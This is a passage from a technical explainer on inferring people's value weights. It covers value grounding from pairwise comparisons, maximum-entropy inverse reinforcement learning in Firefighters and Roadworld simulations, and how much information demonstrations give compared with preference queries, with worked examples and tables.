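| C | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |

The answer for A against B is 0.525, which corresponds to a gap of 0.1. A has two more kilometres of main road than B and one fewer of side street, so 2θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.1. The answer for A against C is 0.426, a gap of −0.3. These trips differ only by three kilometres of main road, so 3θ₁ = −0.3 and θ₁ = −0.1. Substituting this into the equation for A and B gives θ₂ = −0.3. The comparison of B with C adds no information.

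Some choices of trips don't provide enough information to determine the values. If C had no main road and three kilometres of side street, A would differ from it by exactly twice as much as from B on both features. Both comparisons would then give the same equation, 2θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.1. The true values of −0.1 and −0.3 satisfy it, but so do −0.2 and −0.5. The paper excludes such cases with a condition on the rank of the matrix of feature totals.

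The result also depends heavily on exact answers. If the expert says 0.55 instead of 0.525 for A against B, the estimate of θ₂ moves from −0.3 to −0.4. Few people would notice an error this small in their own judgement, but it makes side streets look a third worse than they are. With imprecise answers, a researcher needs many more comparisons to average out the errors.

### Tests in two simulated settings

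Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In Firefighters, an agent with two values responds to a fire in a high-rise building. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, and proximity means saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk. Rules determine each action's true score from the intensity of the fire, the number of occupants, the firefighter's health, whether the equipment is ready and how much the firefighter knows about the building.

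The table gives the scores in one state, with a high-intensity fire, people inside, equipment ready, and a healthy firefighter who knows little about the building. The last column is the weighted sum of the scores, with weights of 0.7 for professionalism and 0.3 for proximity, and doesn't account for what happens afterwards.

| Action | Professionalism | Proximity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update knowledge | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.55 |
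| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Evacuate occupants | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Prepare equipment | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.00 |

Containing the fire has the highest total, although it isn't the best action for either value. An observer who saw one firefighter always update her knowledge in this situation, and another always evacuate, would have no evidence that containment is a good compromise.

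The rules also show how easily a hand-written grounding can go wrong. The paper describes evacuating people as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but the rules take 0.1 off the professionalism score when the firefighter knows it well, probably by mistake. This doesn't affect the test, because the network only has to recover whatever scores the rules produce, but a system that used the rules to advise real firefighters would repeat the error.

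The other setting, Roadworld, is the simulated Shanghai road network, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. Discomfort rises with speed, so a primary road adds 30 units of discomfort per unit of length, while a residential street adds only 1. Comfort therefore conflicts with efficiency, because the primary road is also quicker.

For training, the researchers sampled 10,000 pairs of trajectories in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. The simulated agents that produced these trajectories took a random action 80 percent of the time and otherwise took the best action for the value in question, so the data included many poor choices, which records of optimal behaviour leave out. After training, the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked whether the learned grounding ranked each pair as the true grounding did, treating nearly equal totals as ties.

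In Roadworld, the rankings agreed on 100 percent of pairs under all ten weightings tested. In Firefighters, average agreement ranged from 98.7 to 99.5 percent, depending on the weighting. These results are strong, but Roadworld was an easy test. Its network received the fuel, discomfort and time costs of each road segment as inputs, so learning what efficiency means only required learning that time was the one input that counted. A real expert's idea of comfort might depend on noise, bends or heavy lorries, and somebody would first have to record those features.

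The experiments also used far more comparisons than the theoretical minimum. Roadworld has three features, so exact comparisons among four well-chosen trips would have been enough, but the experiment used 7,000 comparisons over a pool of 2,500 trips. In Firefighters, the scores aren't linear in the features the network received, but they would be if each of the 2,000 combinations of state and action were its own feature, which puts the minimum at about 2,000 trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance whether the scores are linear or which trajectories to compare, so a real dataset has to be much larger than the minimum. They didn't vary the number of comparisons, though, so we know that 7,000 and 10,000 were enough but not how many were necessary.

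The researchers computed every y from the true scores with the formula instead of asking people, so the answers were exact. The experiments show that the network can recover a grounding from perfect answers. The theory already suggested this for Roadworld, so the result is more informative for Firefighters. The experiments don't show how well the network learns from experts who use a five-point scale and sometimes contradict themselves. Real people might have to make more than 10,000 comparisons to reach the same accuracy, although choosing pairs carefully could reduce the number.

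The group's later paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, gives some idea of what happens with coarser answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used answers of 1, 0 or 0.5 for better, worse or equal, though they still computed them from the true scores. In Firefighters, an algorithm that learned from a fixed set of such answers ranked about 86 percent of new pairs correctly on each value. That accuracy was not enough to produce useful policies. Policies trained on the learned scores had a hypervolume of 0, against 40.5 for policies trained on the true scores. Hypervolume is a standard measure of how good a range of trade-offs a set of policies achieves.

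A new algorithm did much better by collecting more comparisons of trajectories from its current policies. It ranked 97 percent of pairs correctly on professionalism and 95 percent on proximity, and its policies scored 39.0. In a driving task with three values, it reached 89 percent on achievement, 88 percent on safety and 75 percent on comfort.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 98.7 to 99.5 percent above, because the two papers used different numbers of comparisons and different test pairs. But they show that a grounding can be bad despite high agreement on random pairs. A policy that maximises the learned scores will tend to find trajectories whose scores are too high, even if they are rare in a random sample. Experts may therefore have to answer questions while the system is learning as well as beforehand, so the grounding would take more of their time.

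### Why the weights are a different problem

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have the three-action problem in mind when they call learning values from behaviour traces "risky" in the later paper. The route-choice paper reported agreement with observed choices, but the risk remains because a grounding can predict every trip that drivers took and still misrank the routes that nobody chose.

The warning does not contradict the conjecture about easily obtained behaviour, because it applies to learning a separate reward function for each value, where an algorithm can give b and c any scores below a's. The conjecture is only about learning a person's weights. Once the grounding is known, b and c already have a score on every value, and an algorithm only has to learn one weight per value from behaviour.

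The invented scores from the three-action example show the difference. Actions a, b and c score 1, 0.9 and 0.1 on one value and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on the other. Let w be the person's weight on the first value and 1 − w her weight on the second. If she picks b, w must be below about 0.83, since otherwise a would have the higher total. An observer also knows that she prefers b to c, because b scores higher on one value and the same on the other. Whether she prefers a to c depends on whether w is above about 0.36, which her choice of b leaves open. The observer only has to estimate w, and the person's choices in every situation are evidence about it, so a choice between options with different scores could settle the question.

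The later paper also uses queries to learn the weights, which fits its design because its method learns the grounding and the weights together, without a finished grounding to start from. In the journal paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat the two tasks as separable and note that the weights could still come from observed choices if the grounding came from questionnaires. For values such as efficiency and sustainability, the grounding could come from a clock and a fuel gauge.

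## Inferring how much a person weighs each value from what they do

Once the grounding supplies the scores on each value, only the weights are unknown. Each person has two weights in Firefighters and three in Roadworld. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn these weights from behaviour with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the technique in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model taxi drivers' routes. Many different weights can explain the same trips, and because drivers make imperfect choices, there may be no useful weights that make every trip optimal.

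Ziebart and colleagues therefore treat a driver's trips as random draws from a probability distribution over all possible trips. They require the average score on each value under this distribution to equal the average over the observed trips. Many distributions meet that condition. They pick the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly, to avoid building in any preference that the averages don't require.

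The resulting distribution is the noisy choice model with every possible trip as an option and β = 1:

P(trip) = exp(total score of the trip) ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(total score) over all possible trips. Two trips with the same total are equally likely, and a trip that scores one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely.

Transport economists have a very similar model, the recursive logit. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, point out that both models treat a trip as a sequence of turns and give a probability for every feasible route. Neither needs a list of candidate routes, unlike older models, whose estimates can vary significantly with the routes listed.

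### From guessed weights to fitted ones

A city has far too many routes to add up Z one route at a time, so the algorithm works through the road network one junction at a time. One round goes as follows:

1. Take the current guess at the weights and combine the value scores into one reward for each state and action.
2. Compute the noisy-optimal policy for that reward by soft value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the trip.
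3. Follow that policy forwards from the starting point, and compute how often it visits each state and takes each action there on average.
4. Compare these visit counts with the person's, and change the weights in proportion to the difference.

The algorithm repeats the round with the new weights for a set number of steps, after which the two sets of counts should roughly match.

Soft value iteration gives each state a value V that summarises all the ways of continuing from it:

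V(state) = log of the sum, over the available actions, of exp(reward + V(next state))

The probability of an action is then exp(reward + V(next state) − V(state)). If the next state is uncertain, the algorithm averages over the possibilities. Soft value iteration gives every action some influence on a state's value, whereas ordinary value iteration uses only the best action.

An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows the effect. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a road before they split. Suppose each route has a total of −5. The lone route's road then has a value of −5, and the shared road has a value of log(2 × exp(−5)), or about −4.31. The driver takes the shared road with probability 2/3, so each route has a probability of 1/3. Some earlier models applied the noisy choice formula separately at each junction, using only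 the best continuation. Those models give the lone route a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, only because of where the roads fork.

The update in the last step is

new weight on value i = old weight + λ × sum over all states and actions of (μ − μ̂) × R_i

where μ is the person's average number of visits to a state and action per trip, μ̂ is the number under the current policy, R_i is the score on value i, and λ sets the size of the step. Visits multiplied by scores add up to a total, so the sum is simply the person's average score on value i minus the policy's average score on it. If the person's trips burn less fuel than the policy's, the weight on sustainability goes up.

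This rule also makes the observed trips as probable as possible. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, write the log-probability of a trip as its weighted score minus log Z. A small increase in the weight on value i raises the weighted score in proportion to the trip's score on i, and raises log Z in proportion to the average score on i under the model. The weights are best when these two effects cancel across the observed trips, which happens when the average score on each value in those trips matches the average under the model.

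A person's total is a weighted sum of her scores on the separate values. If the learned policy matches her average score on every value, it also matches her average total, whatever her true weights are. The algorithm can therefore imitate her successfully without finding her weights, a result that Ziebart and colleagues take from earlier work.

### Working out w for two routes

In the running example, route 1 through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and route 2 on the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Let w be a traveller's weight on efficiency and 1 − w her weight on sustainability. Then

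score of route 1 = −1.8w − 2.0(1 − w) = −2.0 + 0.2w

score of route 2 = −2.1w − 1.2(1 − w) = −1.2 − 0.9w

and route 2 is ahead by 0.8 − 1.1w. A perfectly rational traveller takes route 2 if this is positive, so if she takes it, w is at most about 0.73. She would take it every day with a w of 0.1 and every day with a w of 0.7, so watching her repeat the trip for a year would not narrow the range.

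A traveller who follows the noisy choice model reveals more, because the share of days on which she takes each route depends on how strongly she prefers it. Suppose she takes route 2 on 60 percent of days and β = 1. The log of the odds, log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), is 0.405. Setting 0.8 − 1.1w equal to 0.405 gives w = 0.36. (The answer depends on β. With β = 2, the same trips would give w = 0.54.)

The algorithm reaches the same answer in small steps. It starts from w = 0.5, where the model predicts that she takes route 2 on 56 percent of days. Her actual trips score 0.011 lower on efficiency and 0.030 higher on sustainability than the predicted trips. Both differences mean that w should be smaller, and with a step size of 1 it falls to 0.46. After ten rounds, w is about 0.36.

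A second pair of routes with a different trade-off helps with the perfectly rational traveller. If the faster of two routes is ahead by g on efficiency and behind by l on sustainability, she is indifferent between them when

w = l ÷ (g + l)

For the original pair, the point of indifference is 0.8 ÷ 1.1, or 0.73. Suppose that on a trip to another destination, the faster route is 0.6 better on efficiency and 0.3 worse on sustainability, which puts the point of indifference at 0.33. If she takes the highway on the original trip and the faster route on the new one, w must lie between 0.33 and 0.73. Her choice on a third pair, with g equal to l, would show whether w is above or below 0.5.

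The second pair also tests the model of the noisy traveller. With w = 0.36, she should take the faster route to the new destination on about 51 percent of days. If she took it on 80 percent of days, no w between 0 and 1 would fit both trips at β = 1, so something in the model would have to be wrong.

If one route is better on both values, a rational traveller takes it whatever her weights are, so her choice can't be used to infer them. Where fast roads also save fuel, this may be true of a large share of ordinary trips.

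The estimate also depends on which routes the map lists separately. Suppose the highway has two almost identical exits, so route 2 appears twice. The model predicts more trips on two copies of a route than on one, so the same 60 percent now implies a weaker preference for the highway. The estimate of w rises from 0.36 to 0.99, although the traveller's behaviour hasn't changed. Zhao and Liang describe overlapping routes as a main challenge for models of how people choose among whole routes, and note that researchers have developed numerous corrections. A study of real drivers would probably need such a correction.

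### Results in the two simulations

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they had set themselves. They ran each experiment ten times, using both the true grounding and the grounding learned from comparisons.

The Firefighters experiment used six agents, with weights on professionalism of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With the true grounding, the algorithm recovered every weight to three decimal places. With the learned grounding, the largest error was 0.002. The learned value systems ranked 99.2 to 99.6 percent of random pairs of trajectories the same way as the agents' own value systems. Since the weights were practically exact, the remaining mistakes come mostly from the grounding.

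Firefighters suits the method because its two values conflict, so changing the weight an agent gives each one changes its behaviour. As the weight on professionalism rises from 0 to 1, the agent's average professionalism score rises from 4.26 to 4.89 and its average proximity score falls from 3.51 to 2.91.

Roadworld has three values, and its simulated drivers always take the best route for their weights. The learned policies matched the drivers' visit counts exactly in every run, so they take the same routes from every origin, except where routes tie. But the learned weights were often wrong. The table shows six of the ten drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

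| True weights | Learned weights | Rankings predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to the correlation between fuel use and travel time. In Roadworld, fast roads save fuel as well as time, so a driver who wants to save time makes nearly the same choices as one who wants to save fuel. The algorithm can therefore move weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing any routes. Once the counts match, the update is zero, so the starting weights determine which of the equally good answers the algorithm returns.

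Comfort conflicts with both of the other values, and its estimated weight is never off by more than 0.075. Because the weights sum to 1, the combined weight on sustainability and efficiency is equally accurate. The main uncertainty left by the trips is how that combined weight divides between the two.

### Whether right rankings are enough

In their 2026 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state that the learned function has to be equivalent to the agent's own, not identical to it. By this definition, weights that differ from the agent's are good enough if they rank every trip as the agent does.

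The results in Roadworld fall a little short of that standard, since 5 percent of rankings are wrong for the driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. This error hardly matters for predicting her trips on the same roads. Trips under the learned weights average −6.795 on sustainability and −4.817 on efficiency, compared with −6.798 and −4.819 under her true weights.

The errors matter more if the roads or the cars change. Suppose a new road is 0.3 better on efficiency than the alternative, 1.0 worse on sustainability and equal on comfort. The new road scores 0.20 higher under her true weights, because she doesn't care about fuel, but 0.01 lower under the learned weights, so the app would send her the slower way. A reward function's advantage over copied behaviour in a changed environment therefore depends on having the right weights.

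The learned weights are wrong as an explanation of what the driver values. Her true weights make time twice as important as comfort and give fuel no weight, but the learned weights make time only about 1.1 times as important as comfort and give fuel 15 percent of the total. She would have good reason to object to this description, even if she liked all the routes.

So the method predicts behaviour successfully in both simulations but explains it successfully only in Firefighters. A better report to the Roadworld driver would give a range for each weight, or say that comfort makes up roughly 40 percent of her concerns and that the split between time and fuel can't be determined from her trips. Either would be much closer to what the evidence supports than three weights given to three decimal places.

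### How many trips would be enough

The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of a test with a limited number of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed the visit counts μ from the agents' exact policies, which is equivalent to watching each agent forever. A researcher studying a real person would have to estimate μ from recorded trips, so chance would affect the result.

Statistical theory gives some idea of how much data the method needs. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study maximum-entropy learning when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as it is here. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n once the number of trajectories, n, is large enough, and that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors if the environment is deterministic and the person follows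 the model. In that setting the error grows with the number of weights, not the number of states, which is a further reason to fix the grounding first.

The theorem measures the error relative to the curvature, meaning how sharply the fit gets worse as the weights move away from the best ones. With a single unknown weight and β = 1, the typical error for large n is

error in w ≈ 1 ÷ √(n × curvature)

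For the traveller who takes the highway on 60 percent of days, the curvature is 1.1² × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.29. We can also roughly estimate the curvature for Firefighters from the published averages. An agent's professionalism score exceeds its proximity score by 0.75 when the weight on professionalism is 0, and by 1.98 when it is 1. In this model the curvature equals the rate at which that gap grows with the weight, which averages 1.23. The table applies the formula to both cases.

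| Trajectories | Typical error in w, two routes | Typical error in w, Firefighters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With ten trips, the error is 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they provide almost no information about how much a person weighs each value. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 340 trips, or eight months for a commuter who faces the choice twice each working day. In Firefighters, reaching the same error takes about 80 trajectories of 50 actions each. Matching the reported accuracy of 0.002 would take around 200,000 trajectories, so that figure is a poor guide to what recordings of real firefighters could achieve.

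Correlated values make the problem far worse. Suppose one route is 0.30 better than another on efficiency and 0.28 better on sustainability. Shifting weight between the values barely changes the traveller's choices, and the curvature falls to about 0.0001. Reducing the error to 0.1 would then take about a million trips. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the weights are unidentifiable in a direction with no curvature.

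These are estimates from a formula, and they assume that the person follows the model exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that empirical work is needed to see how their results apply in practice. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) doesn't assume a known grounding, but its rates for recovering a reward from a limited number of trajectories are also theoretical.

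The experiments with limited data are only a partial substitute. Shah and colleagues simulated one type of agent that likes walking on grass and another that likes rocks, and sampled ten trajectories from each on a small grid. Their algorithm received the 20 trajectories mixed together and unlabelled. It found each type's favourite terrain and most of its dislikes, but it also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because no agent had happened to visit them. Ten trajectories per type were enough to learn what an agent mainly wants in a very simple world with strong preferences, which is much easier than telling a weight of 0.3 from one of 0.4.

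In their later paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sampled only 200 trajectories per agent. But that algorithm learned from comparisons between trajectories, so the result doesn't show how well an agent's value weights could be inferred from 200 trajectories alone.

### Simulated drivers and real ones

The agents in both simulations also behaved exactly as the learning algorithm assumes. The Roadworld drivers never made a mistake. The firefighters chose noisily, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated their choices with the same soft value iteration that the algorithm uses. The test shows that the algorithm can recover weights from such behaviour, but not how well it would recover them from the behaviour of real people.

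Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. After discarding unusable trips, they trained their model on about 1,850 trips and tested it on 7,403. The model had weights for 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent for a model that picked the fastest route. On 53 percent of the trips, at least 90 percent of the distance matched.

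This is good evidence that the method can learn something useful from ordinary driving, but weaker evidence about value systems, because Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers together. They suggest that passively observing a single user would make it easy to personalise route recommendations, but did not test this. Split evenly, the training trips would come to about 74 per driver, probably enough for only rough individual weights by the estimates above.

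Real trips also exist for the road network that Roadworld is based on. Zhao and Liang used GPS records from Shanghai taxis and published the relevant data. They replaced the fixed weights with a neural network whose rewards can vary with the destination and other circumstances. It predicted routes better than the conventional models, even with limited training data, which suggests that a fixed weighted sum misses some of what real drivers do.

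Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could check the learned weights in Roadworld because they had chosen the true ones, but nobody knows what weights taxi drivers in Pittsburgh or Shanghai give to each value. A researcher could fit weights to half of a driver's trips and see how well they predict the other half, but the Roadworld results show that the wrong weights can also predict well. To tell whether a driver cares about fuel or only about time, the researcher would need to see trips where the two conflict, or ask her.

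## How much one demonstration tells compared with one answered query

Questions can fill gaps that a driver's recorded trips leave, but one demonstration usually contains more information than one answer because the driver chose it from many more options. The size of this difference determines how many questions a recorded trip can replace and how much more a requested demonstration is worth than an answer.

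### Two options or all of them

Jeon and colleagues treat a preference query as a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. Their framework also has a rule that maps each option to a trajectory.

The rule changes nothing in these two cases, since the options are already trajectories, but it lets the framework cover less obvious evidence. For example, someone who switches off a robot has chosen that over doing nothing. The rule translates switching it off into the robot's movements so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing into the movements it had planned. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same framework to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections.

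If the person never makes mistakes, each answer rules out all the weights under which the rejected option scores higher. When the score is a weighted sum, each answer makes one straight cut through the space of possible weights. A demonstration makes a cut for every trajectory the person could have taken but didn't, although many of these cuts may be redundant. The weights that remain after all the cuts form the feasible set.

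If the person does make mistakes, the learner can't completely rule out any set of weights. It multiplies the probability of each set by the chance that somebody with those weights would have made the observed choice. Jeon and colleagues combine trips and answers in the same way, with a separate β for each kind of evidence. This assumes that the choices are independent once the weights are known.

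### Counting in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, calculate the information that a learner can expect from a choice as

information = H(choice) − H(choice given the weights)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if her weights were known, because she sometimes makes mistakes.

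The second term can't be negative, so the information is at most H(choice). H(choice) is largest when all the options are equally likely, and then it equals log₂ of the number of options. An answer about two routes therefore gives at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and a free choice among 16 routes gives at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

These ceilings lead to a break-even price:

break-even price of a demonstration = price of an answer × (bits per demonstration ÷ bits per answer)

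If a demonstration and an answer each gave as much information as possible, a choice among 16 routes would be worth four answers. At the earlier figure of 19 cents per answer, the choice would be the better buy if it cost less than 76 cents. Doubling the number of routes adds only one bit, so even a choice among 1,024 routes is worth at most ten answers.

Recorded trips pass this test easily once somebody has paid for the recording, but requested demonstrations may not. Merker and colleagues measured the physical effort of teaching a robot and got 3.8 for queries and 31.7 for demonstrations, about eight times as much. At that ratio, a perfect demonstration gives as much information per unit of effort as perfect answers only if the person chooses among more than 300 equally likely trajectories. A robot arm can follow far more paths than that, but most of them are bad under any plausible weights,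 so a sensible person would hardly ever choose them. These figures also leave out mental effort, and a question can be tiring to think about.

### Why real choices fall short

Real trips and answers usually contain much less information than the ceilings allow. In the earlier example with two routes, suppose a learner treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for w, the traveller's weight on efficiency. The table shows how much it can expect to learn from one choice between the city centre and the highway. With only these two routes, the figures are the same for a trip and an answer.

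| Traveller | Information from one choice |
|---|---|
| Never makes mistakes | 0.85 bits |
| β = 10 | 0.45 bits |
| β = 1 | 0.02 bits |

Even the perfect traveller's choice gives less than 1 bit, because the highway is better for 73 percent of the possible weights, so the learner could have predicted that she would take it. Noise accounts for the rest of the loss. At β = 1, the learner needs at least 57 such choices to gain 1 bit.

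Recorded trips also give less information when they repeat the same routes, whereas a researcher who asks questions can change the routes each time. Once a perfectly rational commuter's first highway trip shows that w is at most 0.73, the researcher can ask her to choose between two routes that she would find equally good at w = 0.36. Her answer gives a full bit. After three questions that each halve the range, the researcher knows w to within a range of 0.09.

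Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that an observer sees an action at every step of a demonstration, but only one choice per comparison. A long trip can contain many separate decisions about speed and fuel, but how many of them are informative depends on the roads, and on a motorway there may be few.

### Which kind shrinks the feasible set faster

Jeon and colleagues tested which kind of evidence a learner should request. Their simulated person moved around grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares and had three weights, for red, green and blue. At each of ten steps, the learner requested either a demonstration between two given points or a comparison of two trajectories, choosing whichever it calculated would leave the smaller feasible set. The researchers averaged the results over 50 sets of true weights and checked the learned rewards on four grids not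 used in training.

Demonstrations shrank the feasible set quickly at first and then stopped helping much. Comparisons shrank it more slowly but eventually made it smaller. A learner with access to both did best by requesting demonstrations early and comparisons later. It ended with smaller errors than a learner with only demonstrations and reached that accuracy in fewer steps than one with only comparisons.

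The selection rule gave demonstrations a slight advantage, because the learner scored a demonstration by the average size of the feasible set it would leave and a comparison by the worst-case size. The simulated person also made no mistakes. But the pattern is plausible, because a demonstration rules out many weights at once and a comparison can then target those that remain.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found a similar pattern on a small grid with two types of square. They measured the feasible set as a share of all possible weights. Demonstrations left the smallest set when there were five items of each kind of feedback, but comparisons left the smallest set when the number of items was unlimited.

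Larian and colleagues also tried eight budgets between 1 and 20 items, with 100 random samples for each. A single demonstration left only a very small set of weights, and further demonstrations changed little. Comparisons started with a much larger set and came close to demonstrations only at 15 to 20 items. Demonstrations stayed ahead at every budget tried. The researchers describe comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows, but this happened only in the unlimited case.

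This test probably understates what comparisons can do, because the pairs were random. In another of their environments, where the agent has to avoid lava, random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether the agent touched it, so many of the comparisons were useless. A researcher who chose the pairs carefully would need fewer of them.

### Why unlimited comparisons win

Larian and colleagues prove the result for unlimited data as their Proposition 1. It concerns two feasible sets:

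- H_demo contains the weights under which each truly optimal trajectory scores at least as high as every other trajectory from the same starting point.
- H_comparison contains the weights that agree with the person's true ranking of every pair of trajectories, including pairs with different starting points.

The proposition states that H_comparison lies strictly inside H_demo and has a smaller volume.

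In the proof, a demonstration amounts to a set of comparisons. Someone who demonstrates the best route implicitly prefers it to every alternative from the same starting point, and a complete set of comparisons includes all of those pairs. The complete set therefore rules out every set of weights that demonstrations rule out. It can also rule out more, because it ranks the routes the person would never take against each other.

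In the earlier example with three actions, a person's choice of b implied only that her weight on the first value was below about 0.83. If she also says she prefers a to c, the weight must lie between 0.36 and 0.83.

The proposition depends on the strong assumptions that the person never makes a mistake, that her score is a weighted sum of known features, and that she compares every pair. A city with a million possible routes has about 500 billion pairs of routes, although most of the comparisons would be redundant.

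Larian and colleagues also assume that at least one correct ranking doesn't follow from the demonstrations, and that a set of weights with positive volume fits the demonstrations but violates that ranking. This nearly assumes the conclusion, and it rules out cases such as a town with only two routes, both from the same starting point, where watching the driver and asking her reveal exactly the same thing.

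The extra rankings matter mainly when a driver's roads change. (Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited evidence from one environment can leave weights undetermined that matter in another.)

### When people make mistakes

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* shows that even the first demonstration is not always more informative than the first comparison. Its simulations used 10-by-10 grids with four colours of tile and 1,000 candidate reward functions. For each value of β, which sets how rational the simulated person is, the researchers calculated the expected information from the best available demonstration and the best available comparison, using the same β for both. The demonstration gave more information when β was high, and the comparison gave more when β was low.

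In the example with 16 routes, suppose the routes run in even steps from the most economical to the fastest, and each is best for one-sixteenth of the possible weights. A perfectly rational driver's free choice gives 4 bits of information about her weights, and her answer to a query about the two extreme routes gives 1 bit. A very erratic driver chooses almost at random, so her free choice is often a middling route, which is weak evidence about her weights. A query that offers only the two extremes excludes those routes, so for β close to 0 her answer gives about 2.6 times as much information as her free choice, though both give very little.

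The researchers built an environment to study the same effect. It has several independent issues, each with two possible preferences. Each issue also has two extreme options, which reveal a preference clearly, and a larger number of cautious options, which reveal it less clearly. In the case they plot, the advantage switches from comparisons to demonstrations at around β = 1.

Which kind of evidence is better depends on the number of issues as well as on the person. With a single issue, comparisons are better at every β, because the researcher can offer the two extremes and be sure of asking about the right issue. With many issues, most questions are about issues that don't matter to the person, whereas in a demonstration she picks the issue herself.

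People may also give one kind of feedback more reliably than the other. In a user study, seven people each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. For the demonstrations, they moved a marker with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and it kept sliding if they pressed nothing. They had no time limit on the comparisons, and their answers to those were close to optimal.

Estimating β from people's data, instead of assuming β = 1, significantly improved learning from demonstrations but not from comparisons. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose between the two. A learner that overestimates how well people demonstrate will keep requesting demonstrations when it would do better to request comparisons.

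The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult and told participants which reward to pursue, so the study measured how well people could carry out a given goal. Most drivers, by contrast, can steer their own cars well. They might even choose more reliably on the road than when comparing two lists of travel times and fuel figures, in which case recorded trips would have the advantage. The paper doesn't account for the time and mental effort that each kind of feedback takes, so its results show how much information each item provides, but not which kind takes less time or effort per bit.

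### Demonstrations first, then questions

Bıyık and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence in a method called DemPref:

1. The learner uses the demonstrations and the noisy choice model to work out how probable each set of weights is.
2. It looks for the question with the highest expected information minus the cost of asking.
3. It asks that question, updates the probabilities and looks for another.
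4. It stops when no remaining question is worth its cost.

The costs can reflect how long a question takes to answer or how hard it is to understand. They must be in the same units as the information, so the designer still has to decide how much of a person's time one bit is worth.

Choosing questions by expected information also avoids a problem with an older method, volume removal, which selects questions whose answers the learner can't predict. A pair of identical trajectories fits that criterion perfectly, but the person's answer reveals nothing. Similarly, a self-driving car might ask whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Such questions score low on expected information because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty, H(choice given the weights), which is high when she would be guessing too.

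Bıyık and colleagues argue in a theorem that using demonstrations before the questions gives at least as much information as using them afterward. A fixed set of demonstrations and answers contains the same total information in either order, but a learner that has already seen the demonstrations can choose better questions. The argument is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because DemPref chooses one question at a time and the best next question may not be the start of the best series. In simulations of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

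*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* criticises the general rule of starting with demonstrations. The two papers are compatible, because the theorem concerns when to use demonstrations that the learner will get anyway, while the criticism concerns which kind of evidence to request next. A navigation company that already has its users' trips should analyse them before it asks users any questions. A robot manufacturer that has to request either demonstrations or answers to queries should first find out how well its customers can steer the robot.

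### How many questions a demonstration saves

Bıyık and colleagues measured how many questions a learner needed to reach the same accuracy with and without one demonstration. The table shows the results for three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a target with a Fetch robot arm.

| Task | With one demonstration | Without | Questions saved |
|---|---|---|---|
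| Highway driving | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Fetch arm | 10 | 20 | 10 |

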